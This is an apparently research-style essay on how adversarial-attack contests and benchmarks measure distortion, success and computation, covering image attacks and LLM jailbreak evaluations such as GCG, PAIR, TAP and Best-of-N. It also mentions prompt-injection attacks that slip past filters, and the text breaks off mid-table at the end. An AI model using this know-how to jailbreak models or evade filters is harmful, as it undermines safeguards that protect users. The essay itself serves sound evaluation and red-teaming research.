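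The averages do not show a simple relation either. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* used 1,000 images from the NIPS 2017 contest and a standard classifier, Inception-v3. Smoothing lowered the average L2 distortion of the Carlini–Wagner attack from 4.91 to 3.00, while success stayed at 99 per cent. For projected gradient descent, an iterative attack, smoothing raised the average from 1.80 to 2.10, and success fell from 100 to 96 per cent. A contest scored on L2 would have ranked plain projected gradient descent first, although it makes no attempt to hide its changes. L0 can be even more misleading. An attack that alters a single pixel has the smallest L0 distortion possible, yet the researchers call it arguably one of the most visible attacks.

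A change that hardly matters to a person can also have a large norm. If a picture of black and white stripes, each one pixel wide, is shifted sideways by one pixel, every black pixel becomes white and every white one black. L∞ and L2 then reach their highest possible values, but the picture still shows the same stripes. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019) class rotations, translations and deformations as unrestricted attacks, unlike those that stay within a budget ε.

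Organisers who allow unrestricted attacks need another test of similarity, such as a program that scores how alike two images look, or a panel of people. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* argues that scoring similarity by machine is about as hard as the original classification task. If the scoring program is itself a neural network, an attacker may be able to fool both it and the classifier.

When people judge distortion, the result depends on what they see and what they are asked. Anyone can spot a perturbation when shown the original image, the altered one and a picture of the difference, but people who see only the altered image find it hard to tell whether someone has tampered with it if the change is small. Asking whether someone has altered an image is also a much stricter test than asking what the image shows.

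Brendel and colleagues show the smallest untargeted changes that the five winning attacks in the Adversarial Vision Challenge found against the three winning defences. The changes to images of a lighthouse and a bus are clearly visible, though too small to mislead a person, while those to a parking meter are hard to see. The lighthouse and bus images would fail a test that requires changes to be imperceptible, but pass one that requires only that they not mislead a person.

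Targeted attacks needed substantially larger changes, and these contained features of the target class, such as dog faces or parts of a pizza. If an altered image contains a dog's face, a classifier that labels it "dog" is not obviously wrong. L2 distance can't distinguish an attack that fools the model from one that adds the target to the image, so a person would have to decide.

### Averages that leave out failures

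An attack that fails on an image has no adversarial example whose distance anyone could measure. Researchers therefore often average over the successes alone. Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues (2019), in *Walking on the Edge*, define the average distortion as

D̄ = (1 / S) · Σ D(x),

where the sum runs over the S images on which the attack succeeds. They add that distortion "makes no sense for a failure", which is true. But an attack that gives up on hard images then has a lower average than one that breaks them at some cost.

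Chen and colleagues report an extreme case in which a one-step attack on ImageNet had an average L2 distortion of 0.187, compared with 0.705 for the Carlini–Wagner attack. But the one-step attack succeeded only 1 per cent of the time, while Carlini–Wagner succeeded every time.

The bias is harder to spot when both rates are high. *Walking on the Edge* tested two settings of the Carlini–Wagner attack on CIFAR-10. The attack uses a weight to balance distortion against misclassification, and the best weight varies by image. One setting used a single weight for 100 steps and the other tried five weights for 20 steps each, so both computed 100 gradients per image.

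| Setting | Success | Average L2 over successes | Success with L2 of at most 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One weight, 100 steps | 87% | 0.38 | 76% |
| Five weights, 20 steps each | 99% | 0.56 | 81% |

The first setting looks about a third better on average distortion. If each failure counts as a fixed distance p, the average over all the images is 0.87 × 0.38 + 0.13p for the first setting and 0.99 × 0.56 + 0.01p for the second. The two averages are equal when p is about 1.87, and the second setting has the lower average for any larger p. Because the published figures have only two decimal places, the true break-even point could be anywhere between about 1.7 and 2.1.

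The gap between the two averages, 0.38 and 0.56, could come entirely from extra images that only the second setting broke. Suppose the second setting broke every image that the first did, plus a further 12 per cent. If those extra images took an average distortion of 1.87, the second setting's average on the remaining images would be 0.38, the same as the first setting's. Comparing distortion only on images that both settings broke would settle this, but the published averages do not allow that comparison. The last column avoids the problem by counting successes within a fixed distance, which gives one point on a success-distortion curve.

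Leaving failures out of the average distortion can also make a good defence look bad. *Walking on the Edge* ran a fast minimum-distortion attack called DDN, limited to 20 steps, on MNIST classifiers before and after adversarial training with the fast gradient sign method. The training cut the attack's success rate from 82 to 51 per cent, and the share of images on which it succeeded within an L2 distance of 2 from 70 to 44 per cent. The average distortion over successes nevertheless fell from 1.40 to 1.28, which would wrongly suggest that the training had weakened the model. It probably fell because the images on which the attack still succeeded were the ones that had always needed the least change.

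Fixed-budget attacks do not look for the smallest change, which makes them harder to compare with minimum-distortion attacks. To compare the two, both *Walking on the Edge* and Chen and colleagues ran fixed-budget attacks at a series of budgets and kept the smallest distortion that worked on each image. The result depends on how finely the researchers spaced the budgets, and the extra runs require more computation.

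### The median and the charge for failure

The Adversarial Vision Challenge included failed attacks in its median score. Each failure counted as the L2 distance from the original image to a uniform grey image, according to AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Targeted Attack Track)*.

For untargeted attacks, grey is a natural choice because an attacker could nearly always submit the grey image as an adversarial example. A model gives it one label out of 200, which is wrong for photographs from the other 199 classes. The penalty is therefore a distance that someone with no skill could achieve. It is also very large. The images have 12,288 pixel values, and if these typically differ from mid-grey by 0.25, the distance is about 28. The maximum is about 55.

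In a mean, charges of that size would swamp everything else. Suppose attack A breaks three of five images at distances of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7 and fails on the other two, while attack B breaks all five at 0.8, 0.8, 0.9, 0.9 and 1.0. With a charge of 28 per failure, the averages are:

| Attack | Mean over successes | Median with failures charged | Mean with failures charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.60 | 0.70 | 11.56 |
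| B | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

The median is the same whether each failure is assigned a distance of 28 or 2,800. Failures still affect it, because they rank as the largest distances and so move the midpoint up among the successes. With 87 per cent success, the median falls at about the 57th percentile of the successful distances, and with 99 per cent success, at about the 51st. Once more than half the attempts fail, the score jumps to somewhere near the distance to a grey image. Brendel and colleagues chose the median because outliers have little effect on it, but this means an attack that fails on two images in five can still beat one that never fails.

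The charge also interacted with a tactic used by the team JeromeR, which came first in the untargeted track and third in the targeted one. The team found that its targeted attack failed in many cases, so its final submission returned a training image of the target class whenever that happened.

An attacker could replace the original image with a photograph of the target class. If the model labels that photograph correctly, the result counts as a targeted adversarial example under the rules, even though the model has only recognised a different photograph. This tactic would score close to full marks in a contest that ranked targeted attacks by success rate and set no limit on distance from the original image.

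Submitting a photograph of the target class instead of admitting failure probably gained a team little under the median score. The distance between two unrelated photographs that vary around mid-grey to the same degree is about 1.4 times the distance from either to grey, which is the distance recorded for a failure. An arbitrary photograph would therefore usually add a larger distance than a failure, unless the team chose one that resembled the original. As long as fewer than half of the attacks failed, both distances would be far above the median, so the choice between them would not change the score.

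When defences were scored, an image that the model misclassified before any attack counted as a distance of zero, according to AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge Robust Model Track*. The median distance for a model that mislabels 30 per cent of the original images is therefore at about the 29th percentile of its distances on the other 70 per cent, and a model that mislabels more than half scores zero. This rule discourages teams from sacrificing ordinary accuracy for robustness, which is otherwise tempting. In experiments on CIFAR-10 by Zhang, Xing and colleagues, increasing one setting of their training method raised accuracy under attack from 27 to 51 per cent but lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 91 to 82 per cent.

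The same researchers won the defence track with this method, TRADES, and reported that they beat the runner-up by 11.41 per cent in mean L2 distance. The organisers also list the team first, but their formula uses the median, so the margin in the official score may differ.

A model can lead on the mean and still trail on the median. If the smallest successful distortions are 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6 against one model and all 1.2 against another, the first model leads on the mean by 2.0 to 1.2 but trails on the median by 1.0 to 1.2. Images on which all five attacks failed would affect the mean especially strongly, because each counts at the full penalty.

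The word "mean" may be a slip. Brendel and colleagues call the score the "expected size" of the smallest perturbation, a phrase that usually refers to a mean, just before they define it as a median. Either way, the 11.41 per cent should not be used to measure the winner's lead unless someone recomputes it from the distances for each image.

### Rounding

Most attacks treat pixel values as real numbers between 0 and 1, but ordinary image files store only multiples of 1/255. In the two-pixel example from the start, the smallest successful change was 12.75/255 per pixel. If pixels can move only in whole steps of 1/255, rounding this change down to 12 steps makes the attack fail, so the attack needs 13 steps, which increases its distortion.

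On a large image the errors add up. *Walking on the Edge* starts from a standard approximation, in which rounding adds an independent error of up to half a step to each value. If ρ is the L2 distortion before rounding and Δ is the step, the expected squared distortion afterwards is

ρ² + nΔ²/12.

For a 299 by 299 colour image with Δ = 1/255, the second term alone corresponds to an L2 distance of about 0.59. This is negligible for perturbations of 5 or 10, but the best attacks now find much smaller ones. The approximation also fails for very small changes, because most of them round back to zero.

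The paper's own attack, boundary projection, first gets across the boundary between classes and then moves along it towards the original image. With 100 gradients per image on ImageNet, it succeeded every time in all four versions below:

| Treatment of rounding | Average L2 |
|---|---|
| No rounding | 0.16 |
| Round once, at the end | 1.43 |
| Round after every step | 0.32 |
| Round after every step and adapt the step length | 0.28 |

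The last version has about a fifth of the distortion of the one that rounds only at the end. Most of the gain comes from rounding after every step, which lets later steps correct the rounding errors. Adapting the step length also helps, because rounding is likely to erase a step with an L2 length below about 0.1, which wastes a gradient computation. Changing about 5,100 of the 268,203 values by one level each would produce an L2 distortion of 0.28.

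Rounding can also change how attacks rank. Before rounding, the Carlini–Wagner setting with one weight broke 84 per cent of the CIFAR-10 images within an L2 distance of 0.7, and the setting with five weights broke 81 per cent. After rounding, the first figure fell to 76 per cent and the second stayed the same. The one-weight setting's overall success rate also fell, from 97 to 87 per cent, so rounding caused most of the failures in the earlier comparison. Its adversarial examples evidently lay so close to the boundary that a small error could move them back to the correct side.

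Rounding had a stronger effect on ImageNet, where projected gradient descent with 100 gradients succeeded on 61 per cent of images within a distance of 1 before rounding and on none afterwards. Boundary projection's success rate stayed at 100 per cent.

A fair rule would therefore have organisers round the image first, then measure the distortion and run the classifier on the rounded version. Budgets like those at NIPS 2017 avoid part of the problem because they are whole multiples of 1/255, so an attack that changes each pixel value by exactly ε produces values that a file can store.

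### The length of a prompt

None of these distances applies when an attacker writes a prompt from scratch. The human red-teaming competition that Nasr and colleagues ran in 2025 scored prompts by length instead. A successful prompt earned 5,000 points minus one for each token, and the shortest successful prompt won a prize.

Under this formula, length matters much less than success. A successful attack earns 4,900 points with 100 tokens and 4,000 with 1,000, so making a prompt ten times as long lowers the score by less than a fifth. Length matters much more for the shortest-attack prize, where a difference of one token can decide the winner.

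An attack's length in tokens measures how economical it is. A short attack fits into more places, such as a calendar entry or a product review, and a participant who has removed every unnecessary word has a better idea of which words make the attack succeed. But the count depends on how a model splits text into tokens, so the same message can have different lengths for two models or in two languages.

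An attack's length is a poor guide to whether anyone would notice it. A blunt order to ignore the user can be very short, while an instruction disguised as an ordinary office notice has to be longer. Rewarding brevity may therefore push participants towards attacks that a reader would find more suspicious. Nasr and colleagues found that many attacks that got past filters did not look obviously harmful, and that the filters could not have caught them without flagging many more innocent texts. How often a filter or a human reader flags the text, at a fixed rate of false alarms, would be closer to what organisers of image contests try to limit when they cap distortion.

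A short prompt can still be hard to find. One well-known automated attack searches for a suffix of only 20 tokens, but according to Nasr and colleagues it takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries in all.

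## How computation is counted

Query count, such as the 256,000 queries used to find that 20-token suffix, is one measure of the resources an attack uses. Organisers and researchers also count seconds, gradient computations, arithmetic operations, tokens, money and people's time. The ranking of two attacks can reverse if the unit changes, or if the unit stays the same but the limit changes.

### Units that disagree

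Time limits are easy to enforce, because organisers only have to stop a program when its time runs out. However, running time depends on the processor and the quality of the code as well as on the attack. In *Walking on the Edge*, Zhang and colleagues timed 100 iterations of five attacks on ImageNet photographs:

| Attack | Seconds per image |
|---|---|
| Iterative fast gradient, L∞ version | 1.08 |
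| Boundary projection | 1.17 |
| Projected gradient descent, L2 version | 1.36 |
| DDN | 1.46 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 1.53 |

The iterative fast gradient attack could run about 142 iterations in the time Carlini–Wagner needs for 100. Some of the differences in speed between attacks may arise because different programmers wrote the code. The researchers preferred to count gradients, reasoning that almost all the work in an iteration goes into computing one gradient, which takes one forward and one backward pass through the network.

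Counting gradients makes the comparison independent of hardware, but the rules have to define what counts as one gradient. The team that won both attack tracks at NIPS 2017 ran only ten iterations per image in its untargeted attack. According to Kurakin and colleagues, each iteration used the combined output of eight surrogate models. Each gradient therefore required a forward and backward pass through all eight models, for a total of 80 such passes per image. The runner-up averaged its gradients over several randomly transformed copies of the image, which further multiplies the number of passes.

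A single counted step of an attack on a language model can include even more computation. *Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) tested three jailbreaks, which are attacks that try to make a model answer requests it should refuse, and allowed each attack up to ten queries per request. For GCG, the attack that produces the 20-token suffix, each query included one gradient computation, 128 forward passes to try out candidates, and a full reply from the model, so ten queries included 1,280 trial passes.

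To put the attacks on one scale, Ehghaghi and colleagues convert everything into floating-point operations, the additions and multiplications that a processor performs. A forward pass through a model with N parameters over a text of L tokens takes roughly 2NL operations, and a backward pass about twice as many. For 8 billion parameters and 100 tokens, a forward pass takes 1.6 trillion. They add up the operations of the target, the judge and any other model that the attacker uses to write prompts. Against one version of Tulu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, the results were:

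| Attack | Success within 10 queries | Trillions of operations per request to reach 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| Ready-made templates | 67% | 41 |
| PAIR, in which a second model revises the prompt | 75% | 80 |
| GCG | 52% | 521 |

PAIR comes first if the limit is ten queries, but the templates reach 50 per cent success with about half the computation.

The operation counts are probably more reliable for ranking the attacks than for measuring how much computation each one takes. The judge is a model with 8 billion parameters and typically reads about 2,000 tokens, so by the paper's formula one verdict takes about 32 trillion operations. A reply of 250 tokens from the target takes about 4 trillion. The judge therefore accounts for most of the computation in a template attack, although an attacker who can recognise success does not need one. Some of the published totals are also lower than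 the formula allows. Against two other models, the templates reached 50 per cent success with 8 or 9 trillion operations, fewer than a single verdict takes.

Counting operations also makes large models look robust because each pass through them takes more computation. GCG needed 20 times as many operations to reach 50 per cent success against the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 as against the half-billion-parameter version. The larger model has about 15 times as many parameters, so each pass through it takes about 15 times as many operations. Some of the resistance was real, since GCG's success rate within ten queries fell from 99 per cent against the smaller model to 73 per cent against the larger. The templates needed 2.8 times as many operations against the larger model, and their success rate fell only from 99 to 94 per cent.

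*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues against using operations as the main unit, because outsiders cannot count the operations inside a closed commercial model and a single total doesn't show which resource the attacker is short of. The paper instead counts calls to the target and, separately, calls to the attacker's own model. Each separately generated reply counts as one call, even if the attacker requests several at once.

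Counting calls to the target separately from calls to the attacker's own model matters because attackers can reduce one by increasing the other. He et al. tested 11 attacks, seven of which use a language model to write prompts, and none of those seven kept both kinds of call low. ReNeLLM needed the fewest calls to the target, 3.9 per request on average, but many to its own model, because it may rewrite a prompt repeatedly before sending it. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a benchmark that reimplements published attacks, compares success with the average number of tokens per query, and by that measure ReNeLLM uses relatively few. The two studies ran ReNeLLM under different settings, so this contrast between counting calls and counting tokens is only suggestive.

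According to Ehghaghi and colleagues, multiplying an attack's number of operations by a factor that depends on the hardware or the contract gives its cost in dollars, so the ranking stays the same. That holds only if the same factor applies to every part of the attack. Suppose attack A uses 40 units of computation, all on the target, while attack B uses 20 on the target and 40 on the attacker's own machine. A uses less computation, 40 units compared with 60. But if the target's owner charges $4 per unit and the attacker's machine costs $1 per unit to run, A costs $160 and B costs $120.

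Human effort is even harder to convert into computation. Nasr and colleagues report that more than 500 people took part in their contest, but not how many hours they worked. There is no set rate for converting that work into queries to compare with the 800 allowed to their automated search.

### How the budget picks the winner

Even with the unit fixed, the size of the limit can decide which attack ranks first. Zhang and colleagues give these results for two minimum-distortion attacks on CIFAR-10:

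| Gradients per image | Attack | Success | Average L2 over successes | Success with L2 of at most 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Boundary projection | 97% | 0.49 | 87% |
| 20 | DDN | 100% | 0.63 | 74% |
| 100 | Boundary projection | 97% | 0.30 | 97% |
| 100 | DDN | 100% | 0.21 | 98% |

Boundary projection has the lower average distortion with 20 gradients, and DDN has the lower average with 100. These averages leave out the 3 per cent of images on which boundary projection failed, which makes it look better in both cases. The last column counts those failures, and the ranking still reverses, though the two attacks are only one point apart with 100 gradients.

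Other attacks vary in how much they gain from extra computation. On ImageNet, the L2 version of projected gradient descent succeeded on 63 per cent of images with 20 gradients and on all of them with 100. The iterative fast gradient attack did not improve and had the same average L2 distortion, 4.90, at both budgets. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their limits disadvantage the Carlini–Wagner attack, which researchers usually run for more iterations. Its middling results are therefore weak evidence of how it would perform with thousands of gradients.

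The budget labels can also be misleading. For fixed-budget attacks such as projected gradient descent, the table lists 20 or 100 gradients, which is the number computed in one run. The distortions beside those numbers come from runs at several values of ε, so an attacker would need to do all of those runs to get them.

He and colleagues found a similar reversal on the 8-billion-parameter language model Llama 3.1. They compared TAP, in which a second model writes and revises prompts, with Best-of-N, which tries random variations of one request. TAP succeeded on 60.5 per cent of requests within five calls to the target, compared with 43.5 per cent for Best-of-N. Within 100 calls, Best-of-N led by 96.0 to 91.5 per cent. They therefore recommend publishing the success rate at every budget up to the limit, which gives a success-distortion curve with calls in place of distortion.

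The ranking of defences can also change with the computation budget. Ehghaghi and colleagues ran the PAIR attack against Qwen3-4B and a version of it with extra safety training. The ordinary model resisted the attack better at small budgets, and the safety-trained model resisted it better at larger ones.

Some researchers combine computation and success rate into one number. *TRACE* (2026), a study of attacks that unfold over several messages, divides the average computation per request by the success rate to get the computation per success. For the Llama results, this gives 16.2/0.915, or 17.7 calls, for TAP and 27.4/0.96, or 28.5 calls, for Best-of-N. TAP needs fewer calls per success even though it succeeds less often.

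But the number of calls per success also depends on the limit, because every failed request uses the whole allowance. If the limit had been 500 calls instead of 100, and the extra calls had produced no more successes, TAP's failures (8.5 per cent of requests) would each have used another 400 calls, raising its average to about 55 calls per success. Best-of-N had fewer failures and would have averaged about 45. This assumption is extreme, since some of the extra calls would probably have worked, but it shows that calls per success, like a success rate, should be reported with the limit.

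*Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) subtracts a penalty for extra queries from the success rate. With the weight used in its experiments, a success on the first query counts as 1 and a success that uses the entire budget counts as 0.8. An attack that always succeeds, but only on the last allowed query, therefore beats one that succeeds on the first query for 79 per cent of requests, though a larger weight would reverse that order.

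At NIPS 2017, a tighter time limit could have changed the winner. These were the leading untargeted attacks, with the organisers' best baseline for comparison:

| Place | Score | Median seconds per 100 images |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.782 | 423 |
| 2 | 0.777 | 421 |
| 3 | 0.774 | 497 |
| 4 | 0.769 | 76 |
| 5 | 0.756 | 448 |
| 44 (fast gradient sign baseline) | 0.346 | 17 |

The fourth-placed program earned 98 per cent of the winner's score in 18 per cent of the time. With a limit of 100 seconds instead of 500, it would have been the only one of the top five to finish. The other teams would have written faster programs if the rules had required it, and some were already managing their time carefully. The runner-up, for example, found that three or four iterations were enough to fool undefended networks, so it dropped them from later iterations and used the time on harder models.

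### Work done before the clock starts

The 76 seconds also exclude most of the fourth-placed team's work. The team trained a neural network in advance to turn ordinary pictures into adversarial ones, training it against eight image classifiers. They report using a larger network and more computing power than earlier work of this kind. During the contest, the program only had to compute gradients from one classifier and feed them into the trained network with the picture.

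Whether the program used less computation overall than the winner's depends on the number of pictures, because it also had to be trained. It ran 347 seconds faster per batch, which saved about 4.8 hours over the final's 50 batches. If training took longer than that on a comparable machine, the team used more computation than the winner did, leaving aside the winner's own preparation. Kurakin and colleagues do not give the training time. Over millions of pictures, the training time per picture would be almost zero.

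According to Kurakin and colleagues, when attackers can query the target model, an attack that relies on queries alone usually takes more time per image than one that uses a surrogate model. But it avoids the large amount of computation needed to train the surrogate first, so it can be better for someone who needs only a few adversarial examples.

The rules of the Adversarial Vision Challenge counted queries and running time, but not anything a team did beforehand. The team JeromeR, which won the untargeted track, used 11 surrogate models. Six of them were adversarially trained, which is slow because it requires running an attack throughout training. The team found that directions from these six models transferred better to the target.

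Brendel and colleagues explain that, for each image, JeromeR's program ran two attacks on every surrogate, which produced up to 22 directions in which to change the picture. It then queried the target to find how far it had to go in each direction before the label changed, and refined the best result with further queries. Only the queries to the target counted towards the limit of 1,000, but the surrogate attacks used part of the 900 seconds allowed for ten images.

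An attack with no surrogates would have had to find good directions through queries alone, so a ranking by distortion after 1,000 queries partly rewards preparation. But preparation on that scale was not essential. The team ttbrunner came second in the targeted track with only two surrogates, which the organisers supplied already trained. Its program used the surrogates' gradients to guide a random search.

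The count also leaves out computation spent on tuning and failed designs. The NIPS runner-up chose its step sizes and its schedule of models by trial and error on the development images. The three tracks of the Adversarial Vision Challenge received well over 3,000 submissions, and teams could submit up to five a day per track. The organisers ran each submitted attack against five models on 200 images, so a single submission could make up to a million queries. Teams could use the score to improve their next version, but none of those earlier queries counted against the final version.

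People do much of the preparation for attacks on language models. In tests by He and colleagues, a single ready-made template from an attack called CodeAttack succeeded on 62 per cent of requests to Llama 3.1 with one call each, a level TAP had not reached after five calls. The count of calls excludes the time people spent writing the template beforehand.

Organisers could ask teams to declare their training time and the number of designs they tried, but would have little way to check the answers. They could also supply the surrogate models and ban others, which would equalise that part of the preparation but still leave the tuning uncounted.

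### The argument over caps

Nasr and colleagues oppose limiting the attacker's computation when testing a defence. They argue that testing should establish whether the defence works rather than how hard it is to break. Security researchers therefore assume that the attacker knows the design and has ample computing power, so that the attacker's limitations don't affect the result. If an attack with limited computation fails, it is unclear whether the defence works or the attacker just needed more computation.

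The researchers' own automated search, with its 800 queries, failed to break nine of the 29 scenarios that people broke. Those nine would have looked safe if the researchers had used only the search. It is unclear whether more queries would have broken them too or whether the search was the wrong method.

Nasr and colleagues accept that the computation an attack requires can protect a system, since many real security mechanisms are safe only because breaking them would take more computation than current technology can supply. But they deny that this applies to a defence that can be broken in a few days on graphics processors or 24 hours on a cluster.

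Ehghaghi and colleagues draw a different conclusion from the same tradition of classical security, which rates a system by its work factor, the effort needed to break it. They argue that real attackers have limited budgets, so a weakness matters in practice only if exploiting it is worth the money. Making an attack expensive can therefore be as useful as making it fail more often, and a test that ignores cost misses part of what the defence achieves.

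Both sides agree that a model is secure if breaking it takes enough computation. They disagree about how much is enough, and the amount is also hard to measure. The computation measured for an attack is only an upper limit on what is needed to break the model, since someone may later find an attack that needs less. If GCG had been the only attack tested, reaching 50 per cent success against Tulu 3 would have appeared to take 521 trillion operations per request, but ready-made templates needed 41 trillion. Ehghaghi and colleagues used no attacks adapted to a particular defence, and say that such attacks would probably give tighter estimates. Cryptographers' estimates could in principle be too high for the same reason, but for the standard ciphers they rest on decades of failed attempts to break them.

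The amounts of computation are also small. GCG, which uses the most computation of the three attacks, took between three and ten hours on one graphics processor to process 200 requests with ten steps each. That is one to three minutes per request, far less than the few days that Nasr and colleagues consider too little. *TRACE* proposes to rate a defence by the ratio of computation per success with the defence to that without it. Even a ratio of ten would raise three minutes to only half an hour.

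This much computation might deter someone who needs a new attack for each of a million targets, but it would not deter someone who needs only one attack or can reuse one that has already worked.

Zhang and colleagues also want fast attacks because adversarial training needs them. CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images, so 30 rounds of training with a 20-gradient attack take 30 million gradients for the attack alone, and a 100-gradient attack would take 150 million. This computation can be worthwhile. Without a defence, the best of the attacks that nearly always succeeded needed an average L2 distortion of 0.21. That figure rose to 0.69 after training with 20-gradient boundary projection, but only to 0.24 after training with the fast gradient sign method, which takes much less computation. The training schedules differed, so the type of attack may not explain the whole gap.

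This is a good reason to measure an attack's speed, since training a model requires running the attack millions of times. But it does not answer Nasr and colleagues' argument, because people who test the finished model need the strongest attack they can find.

A contest that ranks attacks almost has to limit computation. Zhang and colleagues write that "Given more time, iterative methods can always find better solutions", so without a limit the prize might go to the team with the largest computer. The limit becomes a problem when organisers use the same runs to score defences. The best defence at NIPS 2017 classified 95 per cent of the adversarial images correctly, but the attacks had five seconds per image and could not query the defence. Nasr and colleagues' argument implies that this score measures those attacks as much as it measures the defence.

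### What organisers can afford

Organisers also cap computation because they pay for the runs, and the cost depends heavily on whether attacks may query the defences they target. Attacks at NIPS 2017 could not, so each ran once and every defence classified the same altered images. If all 156 attacks had used their full 500 seconds on each of the 50 batches, they would have taken about 45 machine-days. If each attack had needed a separate run against each of the 107 defences, the maximum would have been about 4,800 machine-days.

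Running the defences took more computation than running the attacks. Each of the 107 defences had to classify 50 batches from each of the 156 attacks, or 834,600 batches in total. At the winning defence's median time of 51 seconds per batch, this would take about 490 machine-days. Kurakin and colleagues spread the work over 100 cloud machines, which would reduce the time to about five days.

The Adversarial Vision Challenge allowed queries, and Amazon contributed $65,000 of cloud computing to run it. Brendel and colleagues estimated that a full evaluation would take 925 GPU-days, but this covers only the time the defending models need to answer queries. Each attack could also use its own processor for up to 90 seconds per image, which could add nearly 2,100 days for 100 attacks, 100 models and 200 images.

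The knockout rounds cut the time from 925 days to at most 82, but made the results somewhat less accurate. With 100 attacks and 100 models, the first round alone could take 46 days, although it used only ten images. A strong entry was unlikely to finish in the weaker half on those ten images, but one near the middle could be eliminated because of which images were chosen.

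## How three measures become one ranking

Attacks that succeed more often may need more distortion or computation, so the three measures alone do not rank attacks. Most organisers set limits on two of the measures and rank by the third. A more recent benchmark, AttackBench, limits computation and combines success and distortion in one score. Both methods depend on choices that can change which attack wins.

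### Two limits and a ranking

The NIPS 2017 competition capped distortion and running time and ranked attacks by success rate. The Adversarial Vision Challenge capped queries and running time and ranked attacks by median distortion. Using the median in effect fixed the success rate at 50 per cent, because the median is the distortion at which an attack has broken half the images. Ehghaghi and colleagues also fixed the success rate at 50 per cent, but compared attacks by number of operations.

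These rules are easy to apply, but they don't reward an attack for staying well below a limit. With a budget of 16/255, an attack that needs 3/255 scores the same as one that needs the full 16/255. The results also apply only to the chosen limits.

Suppose two attacks, A and B, have the same computation limit and target four images that the classifier labels correctly. The smallest distortions they find are:

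| Image | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 4 | Fails | 0.6 |

With a distortion budget of 0.25, attack A has a success rate of 75 per cent and attack B has a success rate of 0. With a budget of 0.6, B leads by 100 per cent to 75. At 0.4 they tie. A ranks first on median distortion, with 0.2 against B's 0.3, but B ranks first on success rate if distortion is unlimited. An organiser who chose the ranking rule after seeing these results could therefore decide which attack wins.

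*Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues) gives this sensitivity as a reason not to rely on the success rate at one budget. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) also warns that if researchers all use the same ε, they may over time design attacks and defences that work well at that value and poorly just above or below it.

### Success-distortion curves

A success-distortion curve shows the result at every budget. If dₖ is the smallest distortion an attack found on image k, and a failure counts as infinite, the curve is

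S(D) = (1/N) · Σ [dₖ ≤ D].

Plotting an attack's success rate against distortion gives a curve whose height at D is the share of images that the attack breaks with distortion at most D. The curve starts at the share of images that the model mislabels without any attack, never falls, and levels off at the attack's overall success rate. The success rate at a budget ε is the curve's height at ε, and the median distortion is the point where the curve reaches one half.

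A's curve jumps from 0 to 75 per cent at a distortion of 0.2 and stays there. B's jumps to 75 per cent at 0.3 and to 100 per cent at 0.6. A's curve is higher between 0.2 and 0.3, and B's is higher from 0.6 onwards, so the ranking depends on the distortion budget.

If A had also broken the fourth image at 0.6, its curve would have been level with or above B's at every budget, and it would have had the smaller median. The choice of ε could then have changed the size of A's lead but could not have put B ahead.

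An attack can have the better curve without being better on every image. Suppose one attack needs distortions of 0.1 and 0.5 on two images, and another needs 0.6 and 0.2. The first attack's curve is never lower, but the second attack finds a much smaller change on the second image. Someone testing a defence should therefore run both.

### Fixed-budget attacks on the same curve

One run of a minimum-distortion attack produces the whole curve of success rate against distortion, while a fixed-budget attack needs a separate run for each value of ε. If every run gets the full computation allowance, testing ten values of ε gives the fixed-budget attack ten times as much computation as the minimum-distortion attack. If the fixed-budget attack starts from a random point, each run also gives it another chance to succeed.

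AttackBench gives each fixed-budget attack ten runs per image and shortens the runs so that all ten together stay within the computation limit for a minimum-distortion attack. For L∞, the search starts at ε = 1/255, doubles ε after a failure and halves it after a success. Once it has one value that fails and one that works, it keeps trying the midpoint between them. For example, if the smallest ε that works for an image is 5/255, the runs at 1/255, 2/255 and 4/255 fail and the run at 8/255 succeeds. The other six runs then narrow the answer to within a sixteenth of 1/255.

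This equalises the total computation, but each run has only about 100 steps instead of 1,000. A fixed-budget attack that needs long runs will do worse than in a contest that announced ε in advance. There, a minimum-distortion attack would be at a disadvantage because it would keep shrinking changes that were already small enough.

### How AttackBench scores an attack

AttackBench allows 2,000 calls to the model per image and counts each forward or backward pass as one call. An attack that makes one of each per step therefore gets 1,000 steps. Software around the model counts the calls and, once an attack reaches the limit, returns the correct label and a gradient of zero, so the attack can keep running but cannot make progress. The software also saves the best adversarial example found, because some attacks return the last one they tried.

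Cinà and colleagues kept each program's default settings, with few exceptions. One exception was the Carlini–Wagner attack, which usually takes 10,000 steps and had to fit within the limit.

The score is based on robust accuracy, the share of images that the model still labels correctly when the attack may use distortion up to ε. This is ρₐ(ε) = 1 − S(ε) for attack a. The area under its curve is

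area(a) = ∫ ρₐ(ε) dε, from ε = 0 to ε₀.

A smaller area means a stronger attack, but the area also depends on how accurate and robust the model is. To compare attacks across models, Cinà and colleagues construct a reference, a\*, by taking the smallest distortion that any tested attack found on each image. In the conference version of *AttackBench*, Cinà, Rony and colleagues set ε₀ to the smallest distortion at which this reference has broken every image. An attack's "optimality" is then

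(ρ · ε₀ − area(a)) / (ρ · ε₀ − area(a\*)),

where ρ is the model's accuracy on unaltered images. An attack that achieves nothing has an area of ρ · ε₀ and scores 0, while one that matches the reference scores 1. The final ranking uses the average score over several models.

The reference is not the true minimum, because all the tested attacks use gradients and could miss the same adversarial examples. It also uses far more computation than any one attack. For L2 on CIFAR-10, it combines 42 programs that together can make up to 84,000 calls per image. A score below 1 therefore does not prove that a better attack with 2,000 calls exists.

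### What a failure costs

The formula can be applied directly to the four images. This is a new calculation with invented attacks, not an AttackBench result. The reference needs 0.2 on the first three images and 0.6 on the fourth, so ε₀ is 0.6. Each image adds ε₀ − d to the attack's total, where d is the distortion the attack needed, and a failure adds nothing. Dividing by the reference's total gives the optimality score:

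| | Images 1 to 3, each | Image 4 | Total | Optimality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
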